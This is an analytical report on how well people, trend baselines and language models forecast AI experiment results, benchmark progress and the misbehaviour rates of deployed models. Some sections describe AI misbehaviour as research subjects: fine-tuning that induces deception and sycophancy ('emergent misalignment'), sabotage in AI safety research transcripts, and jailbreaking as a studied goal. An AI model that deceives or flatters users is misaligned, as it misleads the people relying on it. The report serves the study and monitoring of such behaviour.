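The social scientists in the Forecasting Collaborative had to predict a year of events outside anyone's control. Forecasts of AI experiments are easier to test fairly, because researchers choose the measurement, the result arrives within weeks or months, and forecasters can record their predictions beforehand. Several teams have collected such forecasts from people, and more recently from language models. None of these teams scored a developer's safety staff on their predictions of a misbehaviour rate in deployment, so the results are evidence about related skills.

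### A laboratory trial of AI help for novices

In 2025 Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI for biology, tested whether language models help novices do the kind of laboratory work needed to rebuild a virus. It randomly assigned 153 people to use either the internet alone or the internet and several language models, some with their biosecurity safeguards removed. Participants had eight weeks and minimal instructions for three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus by inserting DNA into human cells. In the internet-only group, 6.6 per cent completed all three tasks, compared with 5.2 per cent of the group with language models.

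Before the results were in, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people forecast, asked 77 people to predict both figures: 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Parry, Williams and colleagues at the institute report the outcome in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the median forecasts.

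| Median forecast | Internet only | With language models | Error on the second figure | Error if the group had assumed no effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 22 points | 7 points |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 11 points | 3 points |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 35 points | 25 points |
| Measured result | 6.6% | 5.2% | | |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups. Superforecasters came closest on both figures, but they expected language models to double the success rate. The virologists expected far too many novices to succeed, but their medians imply that language models would raise the success rate by only a third. The superforecasters' clearest advantage was in estimating how rarely novices succeed, and it is less clear that they were better at estimating how much AI helps.

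The differences between groups are also uncertain. When Parry and colleagues compared superforecasters with all the other experts, the p-values were 0.73 for the internet-only forecast and 0.24 for the forecast with language models. The virologists' forecast with language models came closer to a clear difference from everyone else's, with a p-value of 0.065. The researchers call the order of the three groups robust, but it changed in just under 25 per cent of samples when they repeatedly resampled the forecasters. A ranking over 12 questions, which used a proper score for ranges, provides somewhat better evidence. Its top 15 forecasters included ten superforecasters, compared with about six expected by chance, and no virologists.

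A baseline of "no effect", which predicts that people with language models will succeed exactly as often as people without them, would have beaten all these groups. The last column shows how much smaller each group's error would have been if it had applied this baseline to its own internet-only forecast. But nobody filed the baseline before the trial, and it is easy to choose now that the result is known. Someone who extrapolated from language models' fast progress on benchmarks would have proposed a large effect with equal confidence, and that baseline would have lost.

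The trial is also too small to settle how much language models help. Its percentages correspond to five successes among 76 people without language models and four among 77 with them. A rough 95 per cent range for the ratio of the second success rate to the first is about 0.2 to 2.8, so the doubling that superforecasters expected may still be right. Their forecast of a 16 per cent success rate with language models is harder to defend, because if it were correct, four or fewer successes would occur only about once in 280 trials of this size.

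If Active Site repeats the trial, the forecasters could be compared more fairly with a statistical baseline. After learning the results, they gave a median forecast of 7 per cent for the group with language models in a 2026 repeat, and 11 per cent in 2030. The matching baseline forecast, that the result will again be 5.2 per cent, can be recorded now. Distinguishing 7 per cent from 5.2 per cent with reasonable power would take about 1,000 people in that group, but the forecasters were told to assume a trial of the original size. A repeat of that size could detect a large increase, but it probably couldn't show which of these two forecasts was better.

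The survey also measured how much the surprise changed people's minds. At the start, the median forecaster gave a 0.3 per cent chance that humans would cause a disease outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Of the 65 people who answered again after seeing the results, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it, and the median fell to 0.2 per cent. The forecasts about the trial could be scored within months, but the trial can't show whether people were right to change their outbreak estimates so little. A single year without such an outbreak would barely distinguish 0.3 from 0.2 per cent.

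Most of these forecasters were not involved in the experiment. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) asked researchers, including the one who would run the work, to predict the results of six AI safety experiments. Weighted by importance, 39.8 per cent of their answers were fully correct, 27.6 per cent were partly correct and 32.6 per cent were wrong.

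### Specialists and a language model on the same research ideas

If people find experiments hard to predict, a language model might do better, since it has been trained on far more papers than any person has read. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, tested this on pairs of research ideas that share a goal, such as jailbreaking a model (getting it to ignore its safety training). The forecaster must predict which idea does better on more of the benchmarks, and the correct answers come from published conference papers.

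The researchers recruited 25 specialists in language processing, five for each of five topics, to judge 45 pairs. About two-thirds had published on their assigned topic, and they spent an average of nine minutes on each answer. The researchers used the majority answer among the five as the group's prediction.

| Forecaster | Correct out of 45 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of five specialists | 22 | 48.9% |
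| Best specialist on each topic | 27 | 60.0% |
| Trained language model | 29 | 64.4% |

The specialists predicted no more accurately than a coin toss. Alignment was one of the five topics, but there too they predicted which method works better, not how often a model will misbehave.

Wen and colleagues call the second row a ceiling for human performance. They chose and scored the best person on each topic using the same pairs, so luck inflates the result. With about nine pairs per topic, the best of five people tossing coins would get 69 per cent right on average. A score of 60 per cent is therefore not evidence that each group contained a real expert whom the others outvoted. The agreement among specialists is also inflated. Individual answers matched the majority 75 per cent of the time, but five coin-tossers would match it 69 per cent of the time, because each person's vote helps decide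 the majority.

The researchers trained the language model, GPT-4.1, on the outcomes of 6,000 earlier pairs and gave it a tool for finding related papers. At least one idea in every test pair was published after the model's training data ended, and the tool could not retrieve later papers, so the model had little chance of remembering the answer.

The model beat the specialists by seven pairs out of 45. If the model's errors were unrelated to the specialists', the two would disagree on about half of the pairs, and luck would produce a lead of at least seven about one time in ten. The model's 77 per cent accuracy on the full set of 1,585 pairs is stronger evidence in its favour, but no specialists attempted that set. Wen and colleagues describe the 45 pairs as a challenging subset, so specialists might also have done better on the full set. In a further test based on 35 unpublished ideas,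 the model got 63.6 per cent right.

Without the special training, GPT-4.1 scored 51.9 per cent even with the search tool, and more advanced models of the time did about the same. Wen and colleagues conclude that these models were guessing, but their scoring rule makes this hard to tell. They asked the models each question twice, with the two ideas in opposite order, and counted inconsistent answers as wrong. Guessing at random each time would therefore score 25 per cent on average. A model that answered 80 per cent of pairs consistently and got 65 per cent of those right would score 52 per cent.

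The comparison also lacks a simple baseline other than guessing. An obvious one is to always predict that the newer idea wins, because both ideas in a pair come from the same paper, and researchers seldom publish a new method that loses to the old ones. Wen and colleagues found that their model's accuracy hardly depends on whether the newer idea won, which suggests that the model was not just applying this rule. But they don't report how accurate the rule would have been, or whether it would have beaten the specialists.

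### Predicting the next score

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) includes simple baselines. It is a benchmark of how well language models plan AI experiments, and one part tests whether they can predict results. Each forecasting question comes from a run, a series of experiments in which a person or a model tries to raise the score on one task. The forecaster reads about the run's earlier experiments and their scores, then reads a description of the next experiment and predicts its score. The test has 1,173 questions from 120 runs on four tasks.

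Jaffe and Sherburn divide each error by the average change between earlier scores in the same run, much as the Forecasting Collaborative divided its errors by typical monthly changes. They cap these scaled errors at 2 so that a few very large errors don't dominate the average.

Two baselines need no understanding of the experiment. Predicting that the run's last score will repeat gives an average error of 0.608. Predicting the run's best score so far gives a lower error, 0.561, probably because researchers go back to their best solution after trying a bad idea. Of the baselines described earlier, the previous-rate baseline is most like the last-score rule, but the best-score rule is just as simple and more accurate here.

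Even a perfect forecaster would make some errors, because training the same model twice gives slightly different scores. To measure this, the researchers ran 24 experiments nine times each. They estimate that someone who knew the true average result of every experiment would still have an error of 0.211. They treat this figure as a lower limit on the unavoidable error, since it leaves out differences in how programmers might carry out the same instructions.

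The best models have closed half the gap between the last-score baseline and this limit, so their error is about 0.41. Measured from the better baseline, they have closed about 43 per cent of the gap. That is substantial skill, but progress has been slow, at about 0.05 a year since GPT-4 Turbo, a 2024 model. If the trend continues, Jaffe and Sherburn expect models to close 90 per cent of the gap by late 2030.

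No people made predictions in this part of the study, so it doesn't show whether researchers would have beaten the models or the baselines. Among the human experts in the wider benchmark, the strongest began by measuring how much scores vary between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1, one of the strongest models in the study, rarely repeated an experiment to check its result. A forecaster who doesn't know how much scores vary at random can't tell whether a predicted gain of 0.01 is meaningful.

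In a separate test, Jaffe and Sherburn made another model, Claude Opus 5.0, think longer between experiments. It then often wrote down numerical predictions before seeing the results, and listed conditions for abandoning a run. The longer thinking made it about 1.38 times as efficient with computing power, but the 95 per cent range runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so there may have been no gain. The test also can't separate the effect of writing predictions down from that of the extra thinking, which included a wider search of the literature.

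### Do models underestimate large changes?

In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) asked five recent models to predict results on eight small machine-learning tasks. Three language models proposed 288 changes to existing solutions, half meant to improve the score and half to worsen it. The five forecasting models saw the current code, its score, the proposed change and the edited code, and predicted the new score. After removing failed runs and unusable predictions, the researchers analysed the remaining 269 changes.

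To combine results from tasks that are scored differently, the researchers divided each change in score by the standard deviation of the changes on that task. Claude Opus 5.5, the best forecaster, predicted that adding one column of data would improve the score on one task by 2.96 standard deviations, and it improved by 2.75. On a task about dog breeds, the model predicted that a stronger penalty on large model weights would lower the score by 1.29 standard deviations, but the score rose by 1.00.

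Bansal and colleagues fitted a straight line to each model's predictions plotted against the actual outcomes. For Opus 5.5, the outcomes accounted for 49% of the variation in the predictions (R² = 0.49). The slope was 0.61, so an actual improvement of 2 standard deviations went with a predicted improvement of about 1.2 on average. All five models had slopes below 1, and the researchers conclude that the models systematically underestimate the size of changes.

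That conclusion doesn't follow, because any honest forecaster with incomplete knowledge should be expected to have a slope below 1. Suppose that two hidden factors each add or subtract 1 from a score, with equal chances. The possible changes are −2, 0, 0 and +2. A forecaster who knows only the first factor should predict either −1 or +1. Whenever the change is +2, she has predicted +1 and seems to have underestimated it. But when she predicts +1, the outcome is 0 half of the time and +2 the other half, so her prediction is exactly right on average. Her R² and slope are both 0.5.

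The two numbers match for every calibrated forecaster, here meaning one whose predictions are right on average at every level. The following check of the published figures is this report's own calculation. Let P be the prediction and A the actual change. For a line that goes from outcomes to predictions,

> slope = Cov(P, A) / Var(A)
>
> R² = Cov(P, A)² / [Var(P) × Var(A)]

If the forecaster is calibrated, the actual change equals the prediction plus an error that is uncorrelated with the prediction. Cov(P, A) then equals Var(P), so the slope and R² both equal Var(P)/Var(A). A calibrated forecaster with an R² of 0.49 would therefore have a slope of 0.49 rather than 1. Opus 5.5's slope of 0.61 is higher, which suggests its predictions were slightly too extreme.

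Dividing R² by the slope gives the slope of the reverse regression, which estimates outcomes from predictions. Users of the forecasts need this second slope because it is the size of the change to expect for each unit of change the model predicts. It should be 1 for a calibrated forecaster.

| Model | R² | Slope, outcomes to predictions | Slope, predictions to outcomes | Correct direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
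| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.80 | 82% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 78% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 76% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.72 | 72% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.62 | 69% |

All five models overstated the changes they predicted. When Opus 5.5 predicted an improvement of 1 standard deviation, the actual improvement averaged about 0.8. When Kimi K3 predicted the same improvement, the average was about 0.6, even though its slope, the lowest in the published analysis, makes its predictions look the most cautious.

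Scaling up the forecasts to correct for underestimation can make them less accurate. Suppose a team reads that Opus 5.5 underestimates changes and multiplies all its predictions by 1.64 to bring the slope up to 1. If the average change is close to zero, and always predicting "no change" has a squared error of 1, the original predictions have an error of about 0.54. The scaled-up predictions have an error of 1.04, which is worse than predicting no change every time. Multiplying by 0.8 instead lowers the error slightly, to 0.51.

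Bansal and colleagues ran each change only once, so part of every measured outcome is noise. The noise lowers R² and the published slope in the same proportion, which leaves their ratio unchanged, so it can't explain the result. Sampling error could matter more. For Opus 5.5, a rough 95 per cent range for the slope from predictions to outcomes is 0.7 to 0.9 if the 269 changes are independent. The real range is wider because many of the changes build on one another. The calculation also pools all eight tasks, and a model's predictions may be too bold on one task and too cautious on another.

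Rescaling all the predictions doesn't change their ranking, so a team that only wants to pick the most promising experiment doesn't need the predicted effect sizes to be calibrated. Bansal and colleagues estimate that the idea Opus 5.5 ranks highest would deliver about 70 per cent of the gain from the best idea available.

The accuracy figures for direction also need a baseline for comparison. The models that proposed the changes had instructions to make the score better or worse, and they often failed. Assuming that every change had its intended effect would have given the right direction in at most about 74 per cent of cases. Only the three strongest of the five forecasters beat that figure, and only slightly. The forecasters didn't know the instructions, so they couldn't have used this baseline themselves, but it does show that much of their accuracy may have come from recognising which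 proposals were sensible.

All eight tasks come from past competitions on the public website Kaggle, so training data describing which tricks worked there may also have helped the models. Jaffe and Sherburn wrote their tasks from scratch and keep them secret to avoid this problem.

### Forecasting misalignment from training data

A better score on a programming task is weak evidence of whether a model will lie. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) ask forecasters to predict misbehaviour directly. They study fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples. Fine-tuning on examples with a narrow flaw can make a model misbehave much more broadly, an effect called emergent misalignment. A developer who could predict this effect from the examples alone would not have to train a misaligned model to discover it.

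For each question, the forecaster gives the probability that fine-tuning one model on one set of training examples will clearly increase one kind of misbehaviour, such as deception or sycophancy. There are more than 5,000 questions, which combine 17 models, 32 sets of examples and 16 kinds of misbehaviour.

Chen and colleagues measured the outcomes with 200 multiple-choice questions for each kind of misbehaviour. In one question, a user asks whether putting all his savings into high-risk investments is a bold and smart move, and one of the four replies tells him his instinct is right. Each model answered every question 20 times before and after fine-tuning. The outcome counts as "yes" if the share of bad answers rose by a statistically significant amount and by more than it usually changes when the same model is fine-tuned on harmless examples.

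The final test has 426 questions about five models that are stronger than any the forecasting system learned from, and about sets of examples it had not seen. This resembles the position of a safety team that knows its old models and has to predict a new one. Seven baselines compete with the forecasters:

- always predicting "yes", always predicting "no", always predicting 50 per cent, and guessing at random;
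- predicting "yes" if most of the weaker models fine-tuned on the same examples got worse in this way;
- predicting "yes" if this kind of misbehaviour increased in most of the past cases;
- stating the share of past cases in which this kind of misbehaviour increased.

The weaker-model baseline is the most similar to the previous-rate baseline, since it predicts that a new model will react as its predecessors did. If nobody has trained a weaker model on the examples, it uses the general base rate instead.

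Chen and colleagues' system uses a language model to read the examples and a formula to make the forecast. A GPT-5 agent searches the examples for harmful patterns and writes a report. A reader then scores how consistently the examples push a model towards each kind of misbehaviour. The formula, a logistic regression, combines four numbers: the score for the misbehaviour in question, the highest score for any kind of misbehaviour, the base rate of the misbehaviour in past cases, and how often the model chose the bad answers before fine-tuning. Dawes recommended the same division of labour, but with a human expert coding the information instead of a language model.

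The system beat all seven baselines and every other forecaster in the study. The table compares its Brier score and AUROC with those of several rivals. About 22 per cent of the test questions had the answer "yes", which determines the Brier scores of the constant forecasts. AUROC is the chance that a forecaster gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen "yes" case than to a randomly chosen "no" case, so guessing gives 0.5.

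| Forecaster | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Always 50 per cent | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Always "no" | 0.22 | 0.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, given the same four numbers | 0.206 | 0.785 |
| Inkling, an open model, without special training | 0.190 | 0.553 |
| Inkling, trained on its own reasoning | 0.177 | 0.542 |
| Always 22 per cent | 0.172 | 0.5 |
| Inkling, trained on past outcomes | 0.165 | 0.682 |
| Chen and colleagues' system | 0.134 | 0.801 |

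This report adds the constant forecast of 22 per cent to their list. Its base rate comes from the test questions, which gives it an advantage, but the system still has a skill of about 22 per cent against it. GPT-5.6 Sol and two of the three Inkling versions do worse than the constant forecast.

Given the same four numbers as the formula, GPT-5.6 Sol was almost as good at telling risky cases from safe ones, but its Brier score was much worse because its probabilities were badly calibrated. Statistical correction can fix this, as it can for human forecasters, if there are enough past outcomes. Without the four numbers, language models had little ability to tell the cases apart. Across 17 leading models given only a description and a sample of the examples, the AUROC ranged from 0.48 to 0.65. Models that predicted their own behaviour after fine-tuning reached only 0.448, but they were weaker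 models than the other forecasters, so the cause may be general inability rather than a particular lack of self-knowledge.

In both this study and Wen and colleagues' work on research ideas, training a model on outcomes helped, but training it on its own written reasoning did not make it better at telling cases apart. The models in both studies started close to chance, so most of their reasoning was probably not worth imitating. Human experts who have never seen their predictions scored may have a similar problem, but neither study tested this.

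Chen and colleagues included no human forecasters. A safety researcher who read the same examples might do better or worse than the system, and this would be simple to test because the questions and outcomes already exist. However, the 426 questions are far from independent. They concern only five models, and a set of examples that makes a model worse in one way tends to make it worse in several.

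The outcomes are also multiple-choice answers, which Chen and colleagues treat only as a proxy for how a model behaves in conversation. Their fine-tuning runs used about 1,000 examples each, far fewer than a developer would use to prepare a model for release. Their system is good evidence that some training failures are predictable from the data, but a developer would need to see it tested against rates measured in real use before relying on it for a release decision.

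## Tournaments, expert panels and staff polls on AI progress

Most recorded forecasts about AI concern what models can do, such as how well they score on a benchmark, rather than how they behave. Capabilities have mostly risen, whereas misbehaviour rates have moved in both directions, so someone who predicts benchmark scores well may still predict poorly how often a model will lie. The capability forecasts still have dates, numbers and in some cases known outcomes, which makes them useful for comparing experts with trend lines. One set comes from a rare poll of people who evaluate models for a living.

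### A tournament from 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute, which later ran the survey about the laboratory trial, held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on subjects such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Hadshar, who wrote about the tournament with the institute, describes a four-month, four-stage process that encouraged persuasive reasons as well as accurate forecasts. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers, and the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports how the participants did.

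Superforecasters were about as accurate as experts answering questions in their own field. The gap between the best and worst groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, or at roughly the third percentile.

Both groups of participants underestimated AI. The table shows the probabilities they gave to what happened on three benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

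| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If we score each group's probability as a single forecast, the average log loss is 2.60 for the superforecasters and 1.55 for the experts, so the experts were clearly more accurate. The superforecasters were more accurate on green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, against median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed about 10,000 tonnes that year, against median forecasts of 320,000 tonnes from superforecasters and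 600,000 from experts.

The experts expected more technical progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. The two groups may therefore have had similar overall scores despite erring in opposite directions. However, this pattern rests on only six questions, and the four about AI all depended on how quickly language models improved, so one unexpected development may explain all four results. Forecasters had also underestimated AI progress in an earlier contest, which the Berkeley researcher Jacob Steinhardt organised in 2021 to predict benchmark scores. Within a year, models had far exceeded the forecast for the MATH benchmark.

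The institute also compared the participants with two simple algorithms, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. Individual forecasters did not beat either. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change algorithm, but they did not beat the one that extends the trend.

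The algorithms did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. Many misbehaviour rates also change slowly, but a no-change forecast doesn't suit every question. It would have underestimated scores on MATH and MMLU by even more than forecasters who expected progress did.

The institute had hoped to use short-term accuracy to decide whose views on long-term risk to trust, but the correlations between the two were all close to zero. People who had forecast well up to 2025 did not tend to be more or less worried than others about the danger from AI by 2100, so their record can't settle the disagreement about that danger.

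### The expert panel and two trend lines

The institute now surveys the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a standing group of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, it asked the panel about the time horizon, a measure devised by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the three steps in calculating it.

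1. METR estimates how long each of its tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, takes a skilled human. For most tasks it pays people to attempt them and averages the times of those who succeed.
2. A model attempts every task several times, and METR fits a curve that predicts its chance of success from the human time.
3. The 50 per cent horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent. The 80 per cent horizon, where the model succeeds four times in five, is shorter.

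An horizon of three hours therefore describes how hard the tasks are for humans. The model may finish them much faster.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expected the best 80 per cent horizon to rise from 1.5 hours when the survey opened to 3.4 hours by the end of 2026.

For a trend baseline, we need the time left and a doubling time. From 20 April to 31 December is about 8.4 months. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the measure, found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and that the trend might have sped up since 2024. More recent estimates are close to four months. With doubling times of 4.2 and 7 months, the baselines are

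> 1.5 × 2^(8.4/4.2) = 6.0 hours
>
> 1.5 × 2^(8.4/7) = 3.4 hours

| Forecast of the best 80 per cent horizon by the end of 2026 | Hours |
|---|---|
| Public, median | 3 |
| Experts, median | 3.4 |
| Trend, doubling every 7 months | 3.4 |
| Superforecasters, median | 3.5 |
| Trend, doubling every 4.2 months | 6.0 |

The experts' median is the same as the slower trend line, so this question can't show whether they predict better than that baseline. Measured as a ratio, their error will be smaller than the faster line's if the final figure is below about 4.5 hours. Someone who picks the doubling time after the result is known can therefore make the experts look good or bad. The baseline also depends on the starting date. The model behind the 1.5-hour figure came out before 20 April. If it was two months old by then, running the faster trend from its release raises the baseline from 6.0 to 8.3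 hours.

On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR reported an 80 per cent horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic. The question is about the longest horizon reached by the end of the year, so the answer can't be lower than that unless METR revises the figure downwards. The figure was already above the public's median forecast, and the experts' median was only 10 per cent higher. Anyone who responded in the last three days could have seen it, so scoring the forecasts fairly would require the date of each one.

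The panel's question runs to the end of December 2026, and METR should be able to settle it. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, points out that METR's tasks still left plenty of room at the 80 per cent level after Mythos, even though the model had nearly exhausted them at 50 per cent. But it is unclear which version of the measurement counts. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's results on 20 November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take humans far longer than the old ones. The panel answered while the old set was in use. If the two sets give different horizons for the same model, the institute will have to choose between them, and the gap between 3.4 and 6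 hours is small enough that this choice could decide the winner.

The panel also forecast when a model would reach an 80 per cent horizon of eight hours. The median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the median member of the public 2037. The experts' two answers imply that progress will slow sharply. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by December means doubling every seven months, but going from 3.4 to eight hours in 2030 means doubling only every two and a half to three years. Even the slower trend line reaches eight hours in September 2027. The experts may have good reasons to expect such a slowdown, but people can also forecast a year and a number without checking one against the other. A team can guard against this by asking for both and showing forecasters what their answers imply.

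### A poll of METR's staff

None of these forecasters worked on the measurement themselves. In a comment on LessWrong, Nikola reports asking METR staff what the best 50 per cent time horizon would be at the end of 2026. Twelve people gave an average probability of 68 per cent that it would exceed 16 hours, and ten gave an average of 29 per cent that it would exceed 32 hours. About half the respondents were technical researchers. Nikola calls the poll very rough and says the sample might expect slightly faster progress than METR's staff as a whole.

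The comment has no visible date, but a prediction-market page, *Best AI time horizon by August 2026, per METR?*, was quoting it by 16 December 2025. People replying to it took GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which METR had added on 19 November, as the latest result, with a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes. From that date to the end of 2026 is about 13.4 months, which gives these baselines:

| Doubling time | Horizon at the end of 2026 | Above 16 hours? | Above 32 hours? |
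|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 10 hours | No | No |
| 4 months | 27 hours | Yes | No |

The staff's probabilities imply a median of roughly 22 hours, or a doubling time of about 4.4 months. That put the staff much closer to the fast trend than the institute's experts were several months later. One person replying to Nikola wondered why the staff's forecast was so far above the recent trend. Early evidence favours the staff, since METR put Mythos at 16 hours or more in May 2026, with almost eight months of the year left.

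The poll is about the closest thing in public records to a scorable forecast by evaluation staff, but it has only two questions, both about the same number. It also concerns a capability that the respondents' employer, METR, measures. Respondents may have known of unpublished results, and some may have helped decide which tasks METR would add. That knowledge is useful, but it makes the comparison with outside experts uneven.

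METR's staff have also been too cautious. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi's commentary on METR's study of AI research at Anthropic, the METR team had not expected a substantial acceleration. They then estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Their earlier expectation can't be scored because it didn't include a number.

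### When models outgrow the test

When METR added Mythos, it posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours "are unreliable with our current task suite". To locate a 50 per cent horizon, METR needs tasks that the model often fails as well as tasks that it often completes. If a model succeeds at most of the longest tasks, METR can tell that its horizon is long but can set only a weak upper limit on it. METR already had this problem with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. It estimated that model's horizon at 12 hours, but Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours.

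"At least 16 hours" therefore doesn't firmly resolve either of the staff's questions. It supports the claim that the horizon would exceed 16 hours, though METR considers any figure in that region unreliable. It leaves open whether the horizon exceeds 32 hours, which the old tasks could not determine. If only the first claim is true, the staff's average Brier score is 0.09, far better than the 0.25 for even odds. If both are true, it is 0.30, which is worse than even odds.

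The staff anticipated this problem, giving only about a 60 per cent chance that the question would have a clear answer, because METR had too few tasks longer than eight hours. Their other probabilities were conditional on METR still reporting something like the existing measure, so their 29 per cent may understate how much progress they expected. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that the horizon will exceed 32 hours. She is sure that METR will report a figure if it doesn't, but gives only a 50 per cent chance of a figure if it does. By her estimates, METR reports a figure in 80 per cent of cases, and the horizon exceeds 32 hours in a quarter of those. Her conditional forecast is therefore 25 per cent, although she thinks the overall chance of exceeding 32 hours is 40 per cent.

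Dropping unanswerable questions causes a related bias. If the test fails mainly when models improve quickly, the remaining questions come mostly from periods of slow progress, and cautious forecasters look better than they should. One forecast that could be dropped this way comes from a METR employee, who guesses in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that horizons will pass 100 hours by the end of 2026 "if we could measure this", but doubts that colleagues could build tasks long enough to check.

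A better rule is to decide beforehand how to score a result that is known only to lie above some limit. For example, forecasters could give a full probability distribution, and if METR reports "at least 16 hours", their log score would depend on the probability they gave to everything above 16. The staff gave that range 68 per cent, so their loss would be 0.39. The score stays proper as long as the limit doesn't depend on anyone's forecast. The same rule works at the bottom of a scale, where a sample may show only that a kind of misbehaviour is rarer than 1 in 200,000.

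METR's new, longer tasks may still produce a figure that settles the 32-hour question, but whoever judges it must decide whether the new measure is close enough to the one the staff had in mind. Under the prediction market's written rule, the market might be declared void if METR stopped publishing a headline result and moved to substantially different benchmarks, though people could still disagree about what counts as "substantially" different.

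### Which tasks, and whose clock?

METR changed its measurements twice between the poll and the arrival of Mythos. In January, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) introduced a larger set of tasks and re-estimated 14 models, with most new estimates falling within the old margins of error. In March, METR corrected a modelling mistake. According to tdko, a LessWrong commenter, this cut the 50 per cent horizon of Opus 4.6 from 14.5 to 12 hours and slightly raised 80 per cent horizons. A forecast that the model's 50 per cent horizon would exceed 14 hours, correct in February, would therefore have become incorrect in March.

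Other reasonable choices would move the figures more. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data, allowing for uncertainty in the human times. Counting humans' failed attempts raised horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If the reported horizon were 16 hours, the true one could then be anywhere from 7 to 37 hours, a range that includes both of the staff's thresholds. But the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis, so a forecast of the doubling time would be safer to score than a forecast that the horizon will pass a fixed number of hours.

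Doubling times treat each doubling of the time a task takes humans as an equal increase in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 models on 228 tasks without this assumption. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for the models, so going from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. His estimates also predicted the models' successes better under several proper scoring rules. These results are a reason to be careful about extending a trend line that spans both ranges.

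The choice of tasks makes an even bigger difference. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46 per cent of the company's own research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. They therefore still failed more than half the time on tasks much shorter than the 16-hour horizon METR reported for Mythos. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts the 80 per cent horizon on real work at about 16 minutes at OpenAI (after his own adjustments) and nine minutes at Google. By contrast, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts 50 per cent horizons of years to decades by the end of 2026 for programming tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. These figures are compatible because each refers to different work, so a forecast of "a 20-hour horizon" can't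 be scored unless the type of work is specified.

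## Predicted and measured misbehaviour rates in deployed models

Time-horizon forecasts concern what models can do, but Williams and colleagues tested forecasts of how often a released model misbehaves. They checked these forecasts against the model's conversations with real users. The forecasts came from deployment simulation, a replay procedure that OpenAI staff built, not from the staff's own judgement. The previous-rate baseline was hard to beat, even with access to the new model and to hundreds of thousands of real conversations.

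### Replaying old conversations

For GPT-5.4, which replaced GPT-5.2, the procedure has five steps.

1. Software removes identifying details from recent conversations with GPT-5.2. Staff draw a random sample of user messages, keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. GPT-5.4 writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has tracked before.
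4. Staff freeze the grader's instructions for each kind of misbehaviour. The share of simulated replies that the grader flags becomes the forecast.
5. After the release, the same grader labels real replies by GPT-5.4, and staff compare the two rates.

The new model writes only one reply per conversation, so the simulation can't show how users would have reacted to it. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues simulated several turns and found no meaningful improvement.

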